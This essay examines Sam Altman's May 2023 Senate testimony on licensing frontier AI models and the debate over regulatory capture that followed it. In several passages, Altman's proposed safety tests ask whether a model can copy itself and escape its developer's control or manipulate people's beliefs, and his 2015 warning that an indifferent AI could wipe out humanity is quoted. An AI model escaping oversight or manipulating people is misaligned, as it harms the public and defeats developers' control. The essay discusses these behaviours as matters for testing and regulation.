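# Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate testimony and the Twitter debate over AI licensing

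## What Altman proposed to the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful AI models. Companies rarely ask Congress for rules that would bind them, and people on Twitter (renamed X that July) argued about why OpenAI had. Some accused Altman of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. Some thought his warning was sincere, and others complained that the senators had called the wrong witnesses to discuss the wrong harms. The argument continued after the hearing, partly because Altman returned to the Senate two years later and urged a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript*.

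OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, in November 2022, and by the day of the hearing the company had "rocketed to public attention" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter asking developers to pause work for six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

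The Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard three witnesses: Altman; Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of current AI. The subcommittee's chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), senators of both parties repeatedly express regret that Congress did not act on social media before it caused harm. Dick Durbin of Illinois, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to "plead with us to regulate them".

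### Licences and thresholds

Under a licensing regime, a developer needs a permit, which the government can withdraw, before building or releasing certain AI models. Altman had in mind frontier models, meaning the most capable models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, are public. In 2023 most people, including Altman, called such models "open source".

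Nobody at the hearing wanted a licence for every model, so the law would need a threshold. It could be a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a new pathogen, or a compute threshold, based on how much computation went into training the model. A compute threshold is easier to administer because a developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use, and a regulator can check the figure before the run begins. Testing what a model can do generally has to wait until the model exists. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger. As training methods improve, developers get the same abilities from less computation, and a fixed compute threshold starts to miss models that Congress meant to cover.

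### How the proposal took shape

In his opening statement, Altman said the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". The wording was fairly mild, but the proposal was more ambitious than it sounded, because a licence covering development would require a company to get permission before training a model. The statement did not mention a new agency or any power to revoke a licence.

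Marcus told Durbin early on that the United States probably needed a cabinet-level body for AI. Later, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, observed that nobody can just build a nuclear reactor, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the plants and governs how companies build them. He asked whether Altman agreed that OpenAI's tools should need a licence too. "Yes. We've been calling for this," Altman replied. Graham asked about an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic. When Graham suggested that the agency should be able to revoke a licence and so put a company out of business, Altman said, "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do."

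A senator suggested the harshest part of the scheme, making the licence revocable, and Altman accepted on the spot. But Altman had raised licensing unprompted about an hour earlier in the testimony. That matters for judging his motives, because it means the senator's suggestion does not show that OpenAI arrived without a plan.

His fullest statement came in answer to John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

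1. A new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", can take the licence away and makes sure that developers meet safety standards.
2. Safety standards built on tests for dangerous capabilities. His example was whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. A model would have to pass specific tests before deployment.
3. Independent audits, by experts who belong neither to the company nor to the agency, of whether a model meets the standards.

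This was the version people quoted. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* treated the licence as the centrepiece of the testimony and noted that Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs".

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, then got Altman to narrow his proposal considerably. She could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast tool. When Altman proposed that people should have to label AI-generated images, she pointed out that Congress could require labels without licensing, and he agreed. He explained that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He thought reaching AGI might take a long time. On this account, GPT-4 would not have needed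 a licence. That is hard to reconcile with his plain yes to Graham, who had asked about "these tools you're creating". No senator asked him to explain the difference.

Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a bill should define the models it would regulate. Altman said a compute threshold would be the easiest way, though he was not sure it was the best, and it would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred capability thresholds, which he said would be harder to write but more accurate. Ossoff asked which capabilities. Altman first offered to send a considered answer later, but when pressed he named two: helping to create novel biological agents, and persuading or manipulating people to change what they do or believe.

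Persuasion does not provide the reasonably clear threshold that biological agents do. Earlier in the hearing, Altman had told the subcommittee's ranking member, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, that the ability of "these models to manipulate, to persuade" was among his greatest concerns, and Marcus had cited a paper reporting that opinionated language models change their users' views. If persuasion sets the threshold, models already on the market in May 2023 were arguably over it, which would contradict the assurance to Hirono.

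Altman was more consistent about who should be exempt from the licence. He told Ossoff that a new law should not stop small companies, researchers working at a smaller scale or open-source projects, though some lighter rules might still apply to them. Later that month, he and two co-authors wrote that models below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) quoted this passage in *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* as proof of an anti-regulatory agenda. The exemption was meant to reassure small developers, but it would also leave most AI products outside the scheme.

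### The written version

Altman's written testimony is looser than what he said aloud. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked for "a combination of licensing or registration requirements", with incentives for compliance. Developers would tell the government what they are building under a registration requirement, but the government could refuse them only if they needed a licence. Congress could therefore have met the written request with a registration law that included no power of refusal.

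The written version was also softer about who would make the rules, and it didn't propose a new agency. Altman asked the government to consider "facilitating" processes in which a broad range of experts and organisations would develop and update safety standards, evaluation requirements and disclosure practices. He was firmer about developers, who he said should test models internally and externally before release and publish the results. He also wanted policymakers to consider applying licensing globally. He had made the same point to Durbin, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.

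Five weeks after the hearing, Altman (2023) gave senators a third version of his proposal in *Questions for the Record*. He supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, whereas licensing had previously been one of two options. He compared these licences with those that governments already require in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He did not repeat the call for a new agency.

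### Rival proposals, and the worry about capture

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach IBM calls "precision regulation". The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses. Companies using AI in high-risk settings would have to assess its effects and test it for bias, and people should know when they are talking to a machine. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, though some tools might "potentially" require a licence. Her best argument was that existing regulators could act on present harms at once. Christopher Coons, a Delaware Democrat, answered that those regulators lacked the money and many of the legal powers to do so, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono objected that the same chatbot can be used to write a joke or to commit election fraud, and she did not see how a rule about uses could separate the two.

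Marcus supported licensing but would have based the requirement on the number of people exposed to a system, whereas Altman would have based it on the model's power. Marcus modelled his proposal on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before they go on sale. Before offering a system to something like 100 million people, a developer would have to make a safety case showing outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms. An agency would monitor products after release and could recall them. In 2023, an FDA-style review could have covered mass-market chatbots immediately, while Altman's licence, as he described it to Hirono, would not have applied until more powerful models were developed.

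Hawley distrusted the agency altogether. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue the developer. Altman seemed puzzled and said he thought people could sue already. Marcus thought that lawsuits, which can take a decade or more, would be too slow, and that existing law left it unclear which rules applied in some cases. Liability doesn't require anyone to define a frontier model in advance, but it works only after someone has been hurt, which is a serious drawback if the feared harm is a new pathogen.

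Hawley also asked about the six-month pause. None of the witnesses argued for it outright, including Marcus, who had signed the letter but said he took it "spiritually, not literally". Altman said that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a fixed-length pause in favour of audits and safety standards.

The suspicion that licensing might serve the leading companies came up at the hearing, before the debate on Twitter. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether Altman worried about a few firms controlling the technology. Altman expected that only a small number of companies would have the resources to train frontier models. He saw "benefits and danger" in that, and said one benefit was that the government would have fewer developers to watch closely. Peter Welch of Vermont, also a Democrat, then asked what could go wrong with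 an agency. Altman said first that it might slow American industry and let China or someone else get ahead, and then that it could create a regulatory burden that "a company like us could handle but a smaller one couldn't". He said the pressure should be on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead.

Marcus told Welch that "the other obvious peril is regulatory capture", and described rules that achieve little except to "keep out the little players". Hawley, who said that agencies "usually get captured", used the idea in its more usual sense of a regulator that ends up serving the firms it regulates. Either problem can occur without the other, since an independent agency could still write rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and a captured one might write hardly any rules at all. Blumenthal warned that companies would also outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific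 expertise.

Altman raised the burden on small firms himself, which counts slightly in his favour. But Welch had asked him for perils, and how much an exemption helps small firms depends on where its threshold is set.

### What nobody defined

Altman gave different answers about who would set that threshold. He told Ossoff that the list of capabilities was "up to you all to decide", meaning Congress. In his written testimony, he left the standards to experts and organisations that the government would bring together, and his answer to Kennedy implied that an agency would decide. In June, he still listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions, along with how to avoid unduly burdening smaller firms.

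Altman was no clearer about the tests. At the hearing he had spoken of "percentages of performance on question X or Y", and Kennedy later asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model must pass before deployment. Altman replied by describing how OpenAI made its own decisions. An internal safety board gave extra review to models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain share of harmful outputs, and sometimes it judged that its understanding of the risks had "converged". He also enclosed the company's published account of GPT-4's risks and how it had tested for them. He did not give a pass mark that an agency could apply to every developer.

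The hearing barely touched on the problem of open-weight models. OpenAI ran its best models as an online service and, according to the written testimony, shared their weights only with Microsoft, so an agency that revoked its licence could have the service switched off. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies. Blumenthal entered into the record a letter from Stability AI, a company known for releasing its models openly, but no such company testified. Altman wanted open-source work to continue below the licensing threshold, and told Welch that a smaller model could still do great harm. No senator asked what should happen if an open-weight model exceeded the threshold. A licence requirement could stop a developer from publishing such a model. It could do much less about a model that was legal when released but became subject to licensing after the agency lowered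 a compute threshold to keep up with better algorithms, which Altman had told Ossoff might be necessary.

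## The charge of regulatory capture

Marcus had warned the subcommittee that licensing might do little except shut out small companies. Some critics on Twitter went further and said that shutting them out was the purpose. FOX Business reported complaints on social media that week that licences would favour early leaders such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft and lead to "regulatory capture". Economists use the phrase more narrowly than most of these critics did.

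### Capture and its relatives

Economists use "regulatory capture" in Hawley's sense, to mean that a regulator serves the firms it regulates. They usually trace the idea to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where he wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Stigler never used the term "regulatory capture" in that paper, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

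Stigler asked why an industry with political power would want rules when it could ask for money. He answered that new firms would rush in to share a subsidy, whereas control over entry keeps the profits with existing firms. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Industries also try to suppress substitutes for their products, as butter producers did with margarine. The margarine example may fit the complaint against Altman better than the airline example does, since a free open-weight model is a substitute for OpenAI's paid service.

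"As a rule" was too strong, and an essay in ProMarket lists it first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a more moderate version of the claim. He accepts that a regulation can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

Rent seeking means gaining income through political favour, such as a barrier to competitors, rather than through better products. Capture is a condition of a regulator, whereas a firm can seek rents from a legislature before any regulator exists.

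In May 2023, the United States had no AI regulator to capture. Most of Altman's critics were describing a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that keeps new firms out of a market. Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro, writing for Econlib, treated the two ideas as one. They accused OpenAI of pursuing rents "through regulatory capture" and described the licence as "hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". Stigler might not have objected, because in his account an industry can acquire a rule while legislators are still writing it. But the two accusations need different evidence. Someone who alleges capture has to point to a regulator's decisions, and there weren't any. A barrier to entry is easier to assess in advance, from the terms of the proposal and the costs it would impose.

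*Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by Bruce Yandle, offers a theory which allows that supporters of a regulation may be sincere. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed federal rules and was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose the costly ones. Some were afraid he would get rid of those rules. He named the theory after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted the laws because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold more when the legal shops were shut.

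In the same way, people who fear dangerous models and companies that fear cheap rivals could both support a licence. One chief executive could easily have both fears. The profits a company might gain from licensing are not evidence that the fear of dangerous models is mistaken.

### What people posted

The best-known posts made different objections. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote that requiring a licence to train models would "further concentrate power in the hands of a few". Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* reproduced the post. Of the posts quoted here, his comes closest to the economists' argument, and his business depended on open models.

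Patrick Hedger, who ran the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group that campaigns for smaller government, treated the proposal as another of the occupational licenses that many American states require for ordinary trades. "Another stupid occupational license just dropped," he tweeted. The comparison is a little loose, because an occupational license covers a person doing a job, while Altman's would have covered a company building a certain kind of model.

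Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the games company Epic, objected on grounds of free speech. BigDATAwire's *Altman's Suggestion for AI Licenses Draws Mixed Response* (2023) quoted him as saying that a government licence to write code was "as abhorrent" as the government deciding who may write or speak. His objection doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, so it would apply even if OpenAI had opposed licensing.

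Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert, thought Altman was stalling. According to Tech.co's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Calls for AI Regulation in Senate Testimony*, she tweeted that a new agency "buys him lots of time to pretend they're unregulated". While Delangue feared a licence that would bind OpenAI's competitors, she feared a long wait in which nobody applied existing law to OpenAI.

Reporters quoted these people because they were prominent, so their posts don't show how opinion on Twitter was divided. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count. Opinion among AI companies was mixed. Alex Ratner, chief executive of Snorkel AI, told BigDATAwire that the proposal was "self-serving", while Florian Douetteau, who ran the software company Dataiku, said licensing was the right approach if it could keep pace with the technology.

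Some critics also pointed to Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who had told some of the same senators in 2018 that he was open to more oversight and a year later called in the *Washington Post* for a more active government role. Sue Halpern drew this comparison in an essay that Common Dreams (2023) carried, and Techdirt took it as evidence that large companies welcome rules once they start to fear newcomers. The precedent makes the request for licensing less remarkable than Durbin had suggested, but it doesn't show whether Altman meant it.

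### The argument, premise by premise

Put together, the critics' case runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI led the market.
2. Open models threatened its lead.
3. A licence has fixed costs, which weigh most on small firms.
4. Incumbents, the firms already established in the market, would shape the tests.
5. So the proposal served OpenAI.

In September 2023, OpenAI was widely seen as far ahead of its rivals, according to *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023).

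The threat from open models is harder to establish, and the usual evidence for it is a leaked memo. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* on May 4, twelve days before the hearing. A "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer who had circulated the memo inside the company in early April.

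Sernau's argument started with LLaMA, a language model whose weights leaked about a week after Meta announced it in February. Hobbyists and academics quickly improved it using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of adjustments instead of changing every parameter. This training cost around $100 for the popular model sizes. In one comparison of ChatGPT with Koala, an open model from Berkeley, people preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were about as good.

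The memo supports the critics less well than they assumed. The $100 paid for adjusting a model that Meta had already paid to train. Some of the open models were also trained on conversations with ChatGPT, so they were partly imitations of the leading model. Patel and Ahmad said they disagreed with the document, as did other researchers they had asked. Matching ChatGPT in a short chat was also much easier than matching it on practical work. In a forum thread with the same title, *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, one user reported that ChatGPT could usually write a working Python module at the first attempt, but every local model the user had tried lost coherence over that length.

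Sernau wrote the memo at Google, not OpenAI, and he advised Google to publish some of its own smaller models, not to lobby for rules. A March 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, is better evidence of OpenAI's thinking. In the interview, which Mollman quotes, Sutskever called open-sourcing very powerful AI "a bad idea", but said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping models closed. So OpenAI was openly worried about competitors, but keeping its own models secret is different from asking the government to restrict everyone else's.

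A more basic difficulty with the charge is that Altman told Hirono the licence was not meant for models as capable as those of 2023. That would have exempted every model in Sernau's memo, so the licence would have been an odd way to stop them. The critics' best answer is that the open models Altman had reason to fear were the later ones. That September, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argued that incumbents were spreading a negative message about open source because they knew it was their biggest threat. Mollman pointed out that Gurley had an interest too, since investors like him profit when startups overtake the leaders.

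The premise about fixed costs is the strongest of the four. Peltzman's examples are drug approval, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010, whose costs led many smaller banks to leave the market. The economist Lynne Kiesling, at Knowledge Problem, applied the same idea to Altman's testimony, arguing that firms often support regulation because it raises their rivals' costs. The licence fee may be a smaller burden than the uncertainty. Joshua Gans, in *The thing about AI I am worried about*, observed that a startup raising money would have to explain to investors that it might wait for a licence or fail to get one. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology policy researcher, told the Washington Examiner that small firms might lack the time or cash for the legal process. By July, Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023) was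 reporting the same fear among smaller companies and researchers. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had by then made its own proposal for licensing "highly capable" models.

How much this matters depends on how heavy the burden is. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, concedes that big restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A licence that can stop a company from building its product is a heavier burden than a kitchen inspection, but Kahn is right that rules can favour large firms without closing the market to others.

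Incumbents would at least have had a good opportunity to shape the tests. Altman offered to send Kennedy's office a longer list of dangerous capabilities to test for, and recommendations of people qualified to administer the rules. Gans expected startups to face criteria "influenced by incumbents". An agency could hardly have avoided asking the leading developers for advice in 2023, because they had much of the relevant expertise.

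Stigler's study of truck weight limits shows how a rule with a sound public purpose can also serve an industry. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and had good reason to, since heavy trucks damage roads. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, but limits also tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. A test for dangerous AI capabilities could likewise have a sound purpose but a pass mark that suited the firms that had advised on it.

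Stigler noted, however, that politics does not always favour the biggest firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. He thought this pattern typical of industries with many firms. Only a few firms were developing frontier AI, but the wider industry had many startups, and some senators were already worried about market power.

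If all four premises hold, it looks reasonable to conclude that licensing would have served OpenAI, but that conclusion concerns the proposal's effect, not Altman's motives. Hedger made this distinction when he told FOX Business that he saw "some noble intentions" in what Altman was doing, and that even if the motives were pure, other companies able to comply with a licensing regime would take advantage of them. That is close to Yandle's theory. However, his example of such a company was IBM, whose witness had told Graham that no new agency was needed, so at least one large incumbent did not want the barrier that incumbents are supposed to want.

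People can accept the critics' argument and still support regulation. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) called licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but recommended a dedicated regulator with enforceable standards. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought it foolish of Donald Trump to say that AI needs no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

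### Whether a threshold protects small developers

Altman answered the charge within days. "Regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold," he said, in remarks FOX Business reported the same week. He also called open-source models and small startups "obviously important".

This does answer Delangue, who had written as if anyone training a model would need a licence. If only a few companies can afford to build a frontier model, a licence for frontier models adds little to the barrier that computing costs already create, because a firm with $100 million to spend on training can also pay lawyers. Bryson, who thought the exemption left too much unregulated, also accused Altman of asking governments to help OpenAI and its backers protect their position in the market. Most of the market critics feared instead that the licence would cover too much.

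The weakness in Altman's reply is that it treats the threshold as a lasting boundary between large and small developers, when training methods keep improving. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The following illustrative example assumes that this rate continues, chip prices stay the same, a licence costs any applicant $1 million, and Congress sets the threshold at a model that costs $100 million to train.

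| Years later | Cost of training a model with the same capability | Licence cost as a share of that | Original cost of the capability that $100 million now buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1% | $100 million |
| 1 | about $17 million | 6% | $600 million |
| 2 | about $3 million | 36% | $3.6 billion |

If Congress sets a fixed capability threshold, as Altman preferred, then after two years the licence covers any developer with $3 million to spend. These are the small firms he promised to leave alone, and the licence by then adds more than a third to their costs. If Congress sets a fixed compute threshold, small firms stay exempt, but so does a developer that spends just under $100 million on a model far more capable than Congress had in mind. The agency could lower the compute threshold sixfold each year to keep up, but the licence would then cover the same small firms as it would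 under a capability threshold.

So a fixed threshold cannot both cover dangerous models and exempt small developers for long. This doesn't make Altman's promise insincere, since he had told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. But he did not say what should happen to small developers once a dangerous capability required little compute. If the capability is helping to create a novel pathogen, there is a good case for licensing them anyway and accepting the burden on them as necessary for safety.

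Lawmakers can avoid part of this problem by exempting small companies directly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, made that argument on X on August 15, 2026 (date confirmed in Ma 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Amodei replied that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, has a $500 million cutoff and, by Amodei's account, exempts companies below it. He also favoured stricter government tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and limits on the pace of the leading models that would not bind developers still catching up.

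A revenue cutoff keeps working as algorithms improve, so it addresses the fixed-cost objection much better than Altman's threshold did, but it also exempts a small company that builds a dangerous model. Strict rules for only the current best models have a similar gap, because a capability that was at the frontier two years ago can still be dangerous. Amodei accepted that open-weight models carry their own risks and supported testing them as they approach the frontier. Anthropic has an obvious interest in looking like the victim of its own proposals, but readers can check an exemption against the text of a law without trusting the company. They couldn't do the same with Altman's 2023 testimony because it gave no cutoff.

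## The case for sincerity, and critics who set motive aside

Because the proposal gave no licensing cutoff to examine, people who wanted to judge it often judged Altman instead. The best evidence that he meant his warning dated from eight years before the testimony.

### A warning from 2015

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal read a sentence in which Altman called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The sentence opens the argument of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which Altman posted on his blog on February 25, 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises startups. He and his co-founders did not announce OpenAI until that December.

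Altman thought an indifferent machine was a more probable threat than an evil one. It could wipe people out while pursuing some other goal, because most goals could make use of resources that people need. He wrote that people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any ill. He also called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such a machine would be very dangerous but assume it was impossible or far away.

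In a second post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces in full, Altman says that the American government and all others should regulate the technology. He adds that Washington would need a new agency because it had lost the tech community's trust. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain checkpoint, they might have to work on computers cut off from any network, or let outsiders review parts of their code. Altman did not ask for a licence, but the post already contains much of the 2023 proposal, including the wish to hinder innovation as little as possible.

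This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman invented the danger in 2023 to hold back competitors. Some people who worry about AI risk suspect that he adopted their language only to win them over. The date is weaker evidence against that, since someone planning an AI company might have started using such language early.

Altman also had an interest in AI regulation in 2015, since he made his living from startups. Calls for regulation were common enough at the time that Dataconomy headlined its report *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015). He wrote in the second post that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", a line that reads differently now that he runs OpenAI. Most founders would count their own company among the good guys, and could sincerely ask for rules that favoured it.

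Altman was still saying similar things in early 2023, when he told an interviewer that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us", as Understanding AI quoted in its account of the hearing. This is weaker evidence of his sincerity, because by then he was selling AI, and talk of its enormous power can attract investors as well as alarm people.

### "No equity in OpenAI"

Kennedy suggested to Altman that he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman replied that he did the job because he loved it.

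The answer left out Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that he confirmed the interest in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who accuses Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission to enrich himself. Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court* reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested Altman had misled the Senate.

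Altman conceded that he had not mentioned the interest to Kennedy, but said people understood what it meant to be "a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had taken the senator for a very sophisticated investor. *Who trusts Sam Altman*, which describes the exchange, calls the original answer technically true and says it is interesting that Altman volunteered it. He did volunteer it, since Kennedy had asked about money in general and Altman could have stopped at the health insurance.

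The stake does not seem to have been a secret. If Rude Vulture reported the testimony correctly, one witness said they had seen it on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember". The same witness said that board members learned only by asking around that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Legal ownership does not show that he stood to profit from the fund, but a board would normally expect to know about the ownership.

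His other investments may matter more. A court filing listed his holdings of more than $2 billion in companies that have done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). That 2026 figure doesn't establish what he stood to gain in May 2023, but at least one tie was public at the time. Helion, a fusion company Altman had backed, announced that month that its first customer would be Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

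Even a complete answer to Kennedy would have been weak evidence of sincerity. Critics on Twitter charged that licensing would help OpenAI, and a chief executive can badly want his company to win without owning any shares. One reader of the 2015 posts guessed that Altman cared more about becoming a public hero than about heading the largest company in history. The omission is more relevant to whether he was candid than to whether he was greedy, because a senator who heard "no equity" would reasonably, but wrongly, have concluded that Altman had no financial interest in OpenAI.

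### What Marcus saw in the room

Late in the hearing, Marcus said that he had sat this close to Altman only once before, and that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically" in a way that did not come across on television. Marcus had criticised OpenAI in his opening statement, calling it "largely beholden to Microsoft" and complaining that humanity had taken a back seat. This made his praise more credible than an ally's, but it was still a judgement of demeanour, which is a poor guide to honesty in someone who speaks in public for a living.

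Marcus no longer vouches for Altman's sincerity. After Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 and argued against regulation, Marcus wrote in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He also cited the undisclosed Y Combinator stake, and now thinks Altman is very good at telling people what they want to hear. The case for sincerity has therefore lost its best witness. That doesn't prove Altman was insincere, because he may have believed what he said in 2023 and changed his mind later.

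### The fear he did not name

People who worried that AI might kill everyone were most disappointed by what happened after Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the end of the human race. According to Tech Policy Press's rush transcript, Blumenthal supposed that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on, on jobs", which was the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman did not correct him and talked about jobs.

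Marcus then pointed out that Altman's worst fear was not employment, and that Altman had never told the senators what it was. Given a second chance to answer, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news and takes the risk of extinction seriously, thought Altman had deliberately avoided telling the Senate that everyone might die, while hinting at it for anyone paying attention.

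Altman's silence is hard to explain under either reading. If he was inventing a catastrophe to frighten Congress into protecting OpenAI, he missed a clear chance to do so, because a senator had just read the frightening part aloud. But if he believed it, he was under oath in front of the people he wanted to act, and he let one of them go on thinking he had meant unemployment. Perhaps he thought the truth would sound absurd and the senators would stop taking him seriously.

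He came closer to it with Kennedy, who had asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us". Altman said his safety tests should focus on that hypothesis. Readers liked this part on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk at length. One commenter thought the hearing's key achievement was that someone had called for testing every cutting-edge model for dangerous abilities and nobody had objected. Another liked the example of a model copying itself, because officials could easily see why that would be serious.

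The same commenter was unhappy that OpenAI would get to recommend people to administer the rules, which looked like a reward for speeding up the race when more cautious research groups had held back. There was also some doubt about how much the senators had understood. An EA Forum reader said the hearing had dealt with core safety issues more directly than expected, but the person who had posted the quotations replied that the rest of the hearing focused much less on those issues.

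Mowshowitz also answered the capture charge, which he saw angry people making on Twitter before the opening statements were over. He thought it reasonable to presume that any chief executive testifying before Congress is saying what suits the company. He added another precedent to Facebook's, since FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had also asked for regulation. But he did not think self-interest was Altman's main motive, partly because Altman had no real salary and (as people then believed) no stake in the company, and partly because Altman would also die if an AI killed everyone.

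Sharing everyone else's fate gives Altman a reason to want safe AI only if he already believes AI is dangerous, and it gives him no particular reason to prefer a licence to some other rule.

Mowshowitz was more convincing when he complained that critics treated anything good for OpenAI as bad for everyone else. He agreed with Hawley that agencies usually get captured, but said he could accept it in this case. He said he would oppose the regulations if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future. Much of the quarrel about Altman's honesty was really a disagreement about how dangerous AI is. People who saw little danger looked for another explanation of the proposal, and OpenAI's profits were an obvious one.

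Zvi later became less charitable. By May 2025, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he was accusing Altman of opposing all meaningful regulation.

### The wrong witnesses and the wrong harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and other AI ethics researchers objected to the choice of witnesses and to the attention that speculative harms were getting at the expense of present ones. If they were right, Altman's testimony could draw Congress's attention away from people AI was already hurting, whether or not he was sincere.

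The critics had a point about the witnesses. Two of the three worked for companies that sell AI, and the third, Marcus, had founded AI companies. Marcus told the senators that a chatbot had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke up for songwriters whose work might have trained the models. Neither the professor nor any songwriter testified, though Blumenthal promised further hearings with academics and members of the public.

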